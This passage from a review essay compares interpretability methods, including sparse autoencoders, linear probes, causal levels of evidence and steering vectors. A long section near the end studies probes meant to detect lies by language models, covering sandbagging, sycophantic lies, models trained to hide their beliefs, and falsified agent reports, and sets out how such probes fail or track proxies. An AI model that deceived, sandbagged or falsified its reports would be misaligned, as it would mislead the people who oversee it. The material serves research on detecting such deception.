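Deleting words needs no such data either, so another technique clearly had a chance on this task. The argument is stronger for concepts that no list of words can capture, such as telling evaluators what they want to hear. But in his 2024 post, Marks expected human inspection to fail in such a case. Researchers name features by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they promote. If "true" and "true according to smart humans" coincide on all those texts, a person might not be able to tell which concept a feature represents. The argument for SHIFT therefore matters most when features are hard to interpret, but its success so far has been with features that are easy to interpret.

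Marks's 2025 essay reports a more demanding test of a related technique. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. With the technique, models still learned to write the code but were up to ten times less misaligned. People also disagree about whether such problems will leave researchers without usable data. One participant in the discussion doubts they will, if researchers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability. Marks himself advises people outside research to try getting better data first.

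### Probes used only as classifiers

Marks defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. On this definition, training a probe and using only its outputs isn't interpretability, because nobody learns anything about the activations it takes as input. The probe would count if somebody studied its direction, for instance by looking at which texts score highest on it and discovering that it responds to something other than the intended concept.

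When a probe classifies better than an SAE, Marks therefore concludes that interpretability was less necessary for the task than people thought, and he denies that the result shows a failure specific to SAEs. He also argues that a classifier restricted to a few sparse features might generalize no better than a probe, even if the SAE were perfect.

The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't show which method gives better evidence. A probe that nobody examines can still show, on new examples, that a label is predictable from the activations. The definition would also exclude a sparse feature that a company used as an alarm without asking what it represents.

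### A complete list or a source of hypotheses

Some of the enthusiasm for SAEs came from the hope of listing everything a model represents. Amodei wants the equivalent of a precise MRI scan that fully reveals a model's inner workings. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make the 30 million at most about 3% of the total. A complete and accurate list would be valuable for safety because researchers could search it for deception, and finding none would be evidence that the model had none. An incomplete list doesn't support that inference because the relevant features could be missing from it.

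The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from this hope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that SAEs were far from capturing a true set of concepts and that it was unclear whether models have one. They still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour. In their own work, a feature that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Anyone could confirm this by reading the prompts. On this modest view, a named feature gives researchers a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from checking it.

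Marks says he never held the stronger hope. He treats SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, and doubts that an exhaustive account would be much more valuable than a rough one. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. He grants that people who counted on a complete list have good reason to change their minds. Gao still wants full understanding, but his team now pursues it with models trained to have simple circuits.

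Those who accept the modest use still disagree about its purpose. Nanda values SAEs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, while Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to cases where the data are missing. He does not insist on sparse features for those cases. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Marks co-wrote, instead trains language models to describe the behaviours they have learned.

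## The view that each method supports a different claim

A third view is that whether a probe or a circuit is stronger evidence depends on the claim being tested. "The model represents honesty" might mean that a classifier can identify honest answers from the model's activations, or that the model uses some direction in those activations to produce its answers. A method can provide good evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second.

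### Five claims about a direction

Suppose researchers have found a direction they associate with cooking, either by training a probe or by labeling an SAE feature. They could make any of five claims about it.

1. *The information can be read from the activations.* The claim gains support if a classifier separates cooking texts from others on new data, and does so better than the same procedure run on random labels. A score near guessing counts against it, although a more flexible classifier might still find the information.
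2. *Changing the direction changes behaviour.* Adding the direction should make the model write about food more often than adding a random vector of the same size does. If the two have the same effect, the claim fails.
3. *The model uses the direction in ordinary operation.* On ordinary text, removing the direction or swapping in its value from another text should change the output in the way the concept predicts. An equally large edit that carries no information about cooking should not. If removal changes nothing, that counts against the claim, unless a backup route has taken over.
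4. *This is the main mechanism.* The behaviour should collapse without the proposed mechanism and return when researchers restore it. A second route that does as much of the work would refute the claim.
5. *The result holds across inputs, concepts and models.* Support comes from repeating the test on cases that nobody chose because they looked promising. One failure refutes a claim about all cases, while a claim about most cases needs a count.

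Evidence for one claim often gives little support to another. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B. Intervening worked best at layer 5, but the probe's accuracy couldn't have identified that layer because it was the same at every layer.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) separate reading from use more cleanly in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer language models with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. A probe could also read how deeply the brackets were nested. On harder versions of the task, its estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet removing the depth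 direction did not lower the model's accuracy. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues edited the quantities that determine where attention goes and found that the depth and distance directions help to direct it. The first removal was therefore evidence against one particular kind of use, and it does not show that the model ignores depth.

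### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives this position a formal basis. It uses three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level does not by itself answer a question at a higher one. The paper's main example is refusal, where $h$ is the activation at some layer and $y$ is 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies.

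| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does $h$ predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting $h$ to a new value $\tilde{h}$ change the refusal rate, so that $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \neq p(y)$? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the edit works on new attacks |
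| Counterfactual | On one prompt $x_0$ where the model complied, would $\tilde{h}$ have made it refuse, so that $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0) = 1$? | The edit would have worked in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Researchers commonly claim to have found a way to control a concept when they have only shown that they can read it from the activations. Suppose $h$ predicts refusal almost perfectly, and a researcher concludes that editing $h$ will control refusal. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both. An early layer might detect the names of weapons, then shift $h$ by one route and trigger the refusal by another. The probe would then do very well on prompts about weapons, but resetting $h$ would not affect the refusal. Probing on such prompts cannot distinguish this model from one in which $h$ causes the refusal,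 but editing $h$ can.

The levels do not correspond exactly to the five claims. Reading falls under association and steering under intervention, but testing whether the model uses a direction also requires an intervention. Because steering may work through a mechanism the model does not normally use, Joshi and colleagues say that its success shows only that the direction can be used to change behaviour. Before treating the direction as a variable in the model's own computation, they want evidence that it transfers to other data, affects only the intended concept and combines properly with the rest of the computation. The claim to have found the main mechanism has a further problem, because several circuits may respond identically to every edit the researchers tried.

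Their treatment of the third level seems too strict in one respect. They hold that counterfactual claims need a structural model of how the hidden variables interact, which ordinary patching doesn't supply. But a language model with its random sampling fixed is deterministic, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens. The difficulty remains when the question concerns a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because the researcher then has to know which edit amounts to recognising harm.

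Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often papers use wording stronger than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers, had a language model compare each claim's wording with its method, and found a possible mismatch in 99 of the 185 they could score. The average rate of possible mismatches was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied work. In 23 cases the wording was two levels stronger than the method supports, as when a paper reports a probe result as "the model encodes X".

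These figures depend heavily on how the claims were coded. The study counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the information. Excusing the claims whose gap came purely from conventional wording lowered the overall rate from 53.5% to 47%. Seven language models that repeated the ratings agreed only moderately. The study is decent evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

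### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues use their distinction between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs to match methods to tasks. In their view, SAEs are mainly for finding concepts that the researcher could not name at the start. These concepts can be familiar. Everyone understands surprise, for example, but a researcher might not have known that surprise makes people click on a headline.

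The evidence Peng and colleagues cite on known concepts mostly counts against SAEs. In two large comparisons, one with 113 classification tasks and another with 500 concepts, simpler methods detected concepts better than SAEs did. In the second, prompting and fine-tuning were also better at steering. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses in detection to imperfect reconstruction, since a classifier that uses an SAE's features can't use information the SAE fails to reconstruct.

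Proponents of this view cite two main successes in finding unknown concepts. In one, researchers trained an SAE on numerical summaries of texts such as news headlines, selected the features that predicted an outcome such as readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. In the other, researchers studied how a language model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was already active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". The model seemed to be planning its rhyme, and interventions supported this.

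These successes support different kinds of conclusion. The headline study supports a conclusion about headlines. Once researchers have a candidate concept, they can label the headlines for it directly and ignore the activations, so the conclusion doesn't involve any of the five claims about a model. The couplet study makes a claim about what a model uses, and the interventions are the main evidence for it. The SAE helped researchers identify "rabbit" as a concept worth testing.

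The boundary has also become less strict. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Peng and colleagues' paper under its 2025 title, which ended with "not to act on known concepts". In the current version, Peng and colleagues drop those words and acknowledge increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts. They drew their distinction to reconcile existing results, so its fit to those results is weak evidence that it will predict new ones.

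### The claim both camps want

This third view settles part of the dispute, since a probe suits reading a known concept and an SAE can suggest unknown ones. But both camps also want to show that the model uses what they have found, and steering and circuit tracing are still competing ways to show this.

The standard of proof is the same for both, and it is hard to meet. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three language models then gave that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. They almost never mentioned the expert when explaining their answers, so the experiment tested whether they were still using the cue internally as they wrote the explanations.

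In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Editing the activations along it had a larger effect than editing them along a random direction with matching geometry. In many papers, that would have counted as a success. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which answer the expert had named.

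The same reasoning applies to circuits. If patching in an activation changes the output, researchers need to know whether an activation carrying different information would have changed it as much. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a meaningful role to an attention head just because the head matters for the task and a probe can decode information from it.

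A failed test is harder to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use is "not established", because the model might use the cue through a route the experiment missed. This caution is sensible, but it means that no number of failed tests can refute a claim about use unless researchers find a setting with few other routes.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studied PolarBERT, a model that processes data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and its final component, the direction head, uses only those numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) found features that tracked the brightness of an event and the quality of the signal, including on separate data. Yet removing or overwriting these features,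 individually or in groups, barely changed the estimated direction. A poor reconstruction can't explain this result, because replacing the summary with the SAE's reconstruction moved the estimate by only 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees for replacing it with the average summary. The estimate was most sensitive to a direction in the space of the 256 numbers that has no simple physical name.

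Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how wrong the first head's estimate would be. The second head's predictions did depend on brightness and signal quality. Whether the model uses brightness therefore depends on the task, and a claim about use has to specify which one.

Philosophers disagree about whether to include this in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to Harding's proposal that a system represents a property only if it uses the information for a particular task. The paper argues that tying representation to a task makes the notion less general, and so less useful in explanations. That may be right for a theory of representation, but for weighing evidence, the neutrino result supports Harding's proposal, because someone who tested only one head would have reached the wrong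 conclusion about the other.

### Whether a method can still fail

Assigning each method a different claim might let supporters of a method explain away any failure. If SAEs lose to probes at detecting a concept, their supporters can reply that SAEs are for discovery. If a discovered feature turns out to mean something else, they can say it was only a hypothesis. Similarly, if a probe's direction doesn't steer the model, supporters of probes can say it was only meant for reading the concept.

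Joshi and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss classifiers that use SAE features and fail on unfamiliar data. They attribute the failure to training data that did not determine which features should carry over, rather than to SAEs as such. They say their framework makes such failures predictable. That would be a good answer if they had used it to predict some in advance, but they acknowledge that this kind of test remains to be done.

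The best reply to the objection is that discovery can fail too. If an SAE suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, people can label which headlines are about protests and may find that those headlines don't get more clicks. Peng and colleagues make this point, but it mainly shows that a single hypothesis can fail. A method could produce hundreds of bad hypotheses and keep its reputation if researchers report only the good ones.

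To evaluate the method, researchers have to count how many of its hypotheses survive testing and compare that with the count for other methods. The headline researchers made this comparison, which their SAE procedure could have lost. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modeling or counting short phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

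This reply is convincing for discoveries about texts, where labels can show whether a discovery is correct. There are no labels for what a model uses internally, so researchers need to decide beforehand which features to test, on which task and against which control. The neutrino study used separate data for finding, validating and intervening on features, and its named features failed on the direction head.

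## What an accurate probe shows

A linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can fit any labels, so its training accuracy is uninformative. On a model with 3,584 numbers per token, fitting 1,000 labelled texts perfectly means solving 1,000 equations in 3,585 unknowns (the weights and one offset). Unless some of the activations are redundant, there are infinitely many solutions, so the training texts don't determine a single direction. The fitting procedure selects one, usually with small weights.

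The held-out test therefore provides all the evidence, and it is good at ruling out luck. On 1,000 new texts, half of them about cooking, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Even 55% would be surprising from guessing, provided the researcher had not tried many layers and reported the best. It is harder to determine why the probe did well.

### Control tasks and selectivity

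A probe may be accurate because the activations already encode the answer, or because the probe has learned to compute it from other information in them. If the activations preserve the whole text, a powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task about the text, so its accuracy would reveal little about the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

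| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a large nonlinear one raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. Nearly all the extra capacity went into memorising, so the nonlinear probe's 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. The nonlinear probe also made different errors, often labelling "Systems" a plural proper noun in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself combined a cue for plurals with a cue for proper nouns.

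Some information may require a nonlinear probe. After Hewitt and Liang tuned all their probes for selectivity, the nonlinear ones were still slightly more accurate at finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. So a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that selectivity relies on a control task that is too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that selectivity gave a misleading ranking. The paper's method, which prompts the model for the tags, scored 74.48% on random tags and so appeared the least selective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the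 assumption that activations can't help with a random task. A trained model's activations carry information about which word it is processing, and the control task requires that information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises needs a long message even if it ends up accurate. These objections make small differences in selectivity hard to interpret, but they don't account for the gap between 26.0 and 4.5.

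A control is more useful when it is designed around the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other, so they had used information beyond position.

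*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. A probe that recognised recipes by their numbered lists would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would have high selectivity without detecting cooking itself.

### Random networks and reverse prediction

A probe might also do well on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's basic word vectors through untrained layers, and a linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% for its second. On accuracy alone, the second trained layer seems to have added almost nothing. But its selectivity was much higher than that of the untrained layers, at 31.4 compared with 20.6, which suggests the probe relied less on recognising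 individual words.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a general reason to expect this. Suppose an input depends on $k$ underlying factors, such as the position of an object in a picture, and a network turns the input into $d$ random features. If each factor can be written as a weighted average of such features, then some linear readout recovers the factors with an expected squared error of at most

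$$\frac{kK^2R^2}{d}.$$

Here $K$ limits the size of a feature and $R$ measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the input. The error shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows, even without training the network.

They therefore suggest predicting in the other direction as well. The usual "forward" $R^2$ is the share of variation in the factors that a linear readout of the activations predicts. The reverse $R^2$ is the share of variation in the activations that the factors predict:

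$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2},$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation, $z(x)$ is the list of factors, and $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting linear map and offset. Imagine an activation with 100 numbers of equal variance, of which two are the factors themselves and 98 have no linear relation to them. A probe reads the factors perfectly, so the forward $R^2$ is 1. The factors account for only 2 of the 100 units of variance, so the reverse $R^2$ is 0.02.

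In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two factors at random, scrambled them through 256 fixed cosine functions and passed the result to a small network. With random weights, the forward $R^2$ reached about 1 at a width of roughly 100, while the reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2. Networks of width 1,024 trained to output the factors also had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000. Their reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without one. The three kinds of network therefore had nearly the same probe accuracy despite very different internal geometry.

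This is a strong argument for running every probe on an untrained copy of the model, but a weaker one for thinking that successful probes on trained models mean little. Two smoothly varying factors are easy targets, whereas "this answer is deceptive" is a far more complicated function of the text, and $R$ could be so large that no realistic width would be enough. Training also mattered in the paper's own experiments. A probe recovered the positions of people and animals in drawings with a forward $R^2$ of 0.88 on DINOv3, a trained image model, and 0.33 on the untrained version. Tuning the probe's penalty raised the untrained figure to 0.66, but a gap remained.

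The reverse test also sets a demanding standard. Kutluozen and colleagues use the term "linear world model" only when the chosen factors account for most of the variation in the activations. DINOv3 falls well short, scoring 0.18, compared with 0.02 without training. But when an activation encodes thousands of factors, a few of them cannot account for most of its variation. A language model could have a good direction for cooking and still get a reverse $R^2$ close to zero. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that a low score doesn't rule out other kinds of structure. All the real models they tested process images, and nobody knows yet what scores would be typical for language models.

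### Why a probe's weights can mislead

A probe's weights may not point along the concept, even when the probe reads something the model learned in training. In the earlier example, the concept lay along (1, 0), but the best weights were (1, −1) because subtracting the second number removed an unrelated quantity from the first. Someone who took those weights as a description of the model would conclude that the second number matters as much to cooking as the first, when it has nothing to do with cooking.

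Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described this problem for brain imaging, in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. They distinguish the weights, which extract a signal, from the pattern, which shows how the activations vary with the signal. For a single probe, one gets the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations:

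$$a \propto \Sigma_x w.$$

Suppose the amount of cooking has a variance of 1 and the unrelated quantity a variance of 4. Then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the direction of the concept.

For a probe fitted by least squares to two classes, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages. This helps explain why, in the experiment by Zou and colleagues, the logistic-regression direction predicted best but barely steered the model, while the difference in averages did better overall. But if the cooking texts also contain more numbered lists, the difference in averages includes the direction for numbered lists, and correcting with the covariance matrix does not separate it from the direction for cooking.

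### Erasing what the probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed amnesic probing to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They train a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, delete the probe's direction from the activations, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how much worse it predicts words.

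One round of deletion is often not enough, for the reason Haufe and colleagues identified. In the cooking example, deleting (1, −1) leaves a mixture of the concept and twice the unrelated quantity. This mixture still correlates with cooking at about 0.24, so a second probe could partly predict cooking from it. A second deletion removes the mixture, but since the example has only two dimensions, it also removes everything else.

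Repeated deletion does damage of its own, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. They also gave the correct labels back to the model in another form to see whether its predictions recovered. Probes could read both part of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT, but deleting part of speech hurt word prediction badly, while deleting phrase boundaries made almost no difference. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much the model relied on the information.

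A drop in performance is still hard to attribute to the property alone, because each deleted direction may also carry information correlated with it. If performance doesn't change, later layers may have used a nonlinear trace of the property that no linear probe could find. Amnesic probing is better evidence than probe accuracy about whether a model uses a property, but it depends heavily on its controls.

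### Probes for deception

People would most like to trust probes that detect deception, and researchers have tested these probes unusually hard. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained several of the best-known ones. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), one was trained on true scientific facts placed after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The facts were the same in both conditions, so the probe could not use the wording of the answer to tell the conditions apart. Another was trained on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive somebody.

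The reported scores were very high. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, cite a detection rate of at least 96% with false alarms on 1% of honest responses. When they repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

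A probe with a good AUROC can still have this sort of weakness. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of what a different model, Gemini, had done. It therefore needed no access to the state of the model that falsified the report, which makes it a possible monitor but poor evidence about what a deceiving model represents.

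### Transfer to other kinds of lie

How well such a probe transfers depends on how the new data differs from the training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography scored a perfect 1.000 on lies about science and history, and every other combination of the three subjects gave the same result. But each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* cautions that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared.

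Probes have more trouble when the kind of lie changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. The gap was smaller in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. That training seems to move sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood in activation space, so which lies a probe detects may depend on how developers trained the model after pretraining.

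Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Apollo's role-plays and tested it on three other deception datasets. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.706 and 0.874 at two stages of an insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, so those directions did contain the information needed to detect deception.

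Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe each of the 100 directions, using the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and judge which directions would generalize. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the first insider-trading task, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. This bears on the wider dispute because supporters of sparse features also name directions by looking at examples, and here doing so improved a probe without labels from the new task. It is one result on one model, with no intervention to check the descriptions.

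Researchers had prompted all these lies. Cooney and colleagues also trained models to lie. In earlier tests, a model trained to say something false might have come to believe it, in which case it wasn't lying and a detector would be right not to flag it. To avoid this problem, Cooney and colleagues used models whose written reasoning revealed what they believed. One model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

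On 13 such models, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A new probe called Did-You-Lie, which reads the activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, though Cooney and colleagues point out that their way of verifying beliefs favoured it.

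### Deception or something that accompanies it

Kumar used Apollo-style honest and dishonest instructions on the Gemma 3 models and got AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. On the largest model, the probe scored 0.998 on these examples and 1.000 on the real lies. These results suggest that the probe was responding to the instruction to lie, or perhaps to an intention that the model never carried out, rather than to false answers.

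Kumar also asked the models to answer in different styles, such as those of a pirate, a robot and Shakespeare. The probe's average AUROC on the largest model fell to 0.485. Training on four of the eight styles raised it to 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the drop, but that comparison used a different layer, where the probe already averaged about 0.92 without the extra training, so the choice of layer seems to have mattered as much as the variety of the data.

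Von Klinski and colleagues tested for proxies directly. They had models answer factual questions as themselves and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. If each answer follows the prompt that produced it, a probe can succeed just by detecting the character, so they also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. In a separate test of compliance, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, the model was told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

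| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score far below 0.5 means that the probe ranked the answers the wrong way round. On the compliance test, most earlier probes reliably scored obedient wrong answers as the truthful ones. This is understandable because, in ordinary data, a model that has learned to be honest complies with its training when it tells the truth. Honesty and compliance therefore go together, and a probe can fit the data without separating them.

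Von Klinski and colleagues separated them by adding examples in which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. Their probe's perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, since they built the training data for that purpose. The 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained no such characters. It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. They count any statement that contradicts the assistant's normal beliefs as a lie, but a probe for intent to deceive could reasonably classify these cases differently. That reasoning does not apply to the compliance test, which involves no character.

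### What a well-controlled probe establishes

These results weaken one premise in the case for probes, that a direction will score badly on a large labelled test if it doesn't match its concept. Several deception probes scored above 0.9 while tracking instructions or compliance, because the test examples mixed deception with these proxies in the same way as the training examples. A smaller set of examples that separated the concept from its likely proxy exposed the fault, which the large test had missed. Fixing the label beforehand did help, because everyone could agree on what counted as a failure.

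A probe that passes such tests and also beats the random-label and untrained-network baselines establishes the first of the five claims, that the information can be read from the activations. If the probe is linear, a single weighted sum is enough to extract the information, at that layer and on the kinds of text the researchers tried. The second and third claims, that changing the direction changes behaviour and that the model uses it, need an intervention, and a high AUROC does little to predict the result. Amnesic probing can support the third claim but cannot settle the fourth, that this is the main mechanism, because performance could also drop after erasure if the model used several mechanisms.

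Probes are best suited to the fifth claim, that the result holds generally, because they are easy to run on other datasets. Even so, the evidence for the best-tested probe here covers only three models and three suspected proxies. On one of those models, Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie passed all three proxy tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Some other proxy must be involved, and nobody has identified it.

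## What a successful steering experiment shows

Even if a probe passes every control, the model may not use the information the probe detects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into a network's layers. Steering is like changing the temperature, because researchers alter the network's activations and observe how its output changes.

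### Making and applying a steering vector

To make a steering vector for flattery, a researcher might write a few hundred questions and give each one two answers, one flattering and one candid. They run the model on both versions, record the activation at one layer and one token, and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the flattering version of question $i$, and $h_i^{-}$ is the activation for the candid version. Both versions have the same topic, so it largely cancels. Any consistent difference between the versions remains, whether or not the researcher intended it. For example, if the flattering answer is always option A, the vector partly encodes the letter A.

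While the model answers a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector at the same layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value steers away from flattery. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 adds the average difference between the two sets of answers. The same $\alpha$ can steer one model weakly and another very strongly. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) therefore tuned $\alpha$ separately for each method and model, and compared methods by how far each edit moved the activation.

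Steering is causal evidence because the researcher runs the same prompt through the same weights twice, adding the vector in only one run. If the answers differ by more than random sampling would explain, the vector caused the difference. A probe score can't establish causation, because prompts with high scores differ from other prompts in many ways.

A successful steering experiment therefore supports the second of the five claims, that changing the direction changes behaviour. It is much weaker evidence for the third, that the model uses the direction in ordinary operation, because steering can change behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

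### A direction that works without being used

Suppose an activation has two numbers, $a$ and $b$. $a$ is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The output depends only on $b$, which is always 0 on real text, so the model never uses the concept at this point.

A researcher now patches a text without the concept, (−1, 0), towards a text with it, (1, 0), along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along a direction means replacing only the part of the activation that lies along it:

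$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\right)v$$

The source lies at $1/\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal and the base at $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference is $\sqrt{2}$. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the base (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). This changes $b$ from 0 to 1, so the output changes even though the model does not read the concept from the diagonal.

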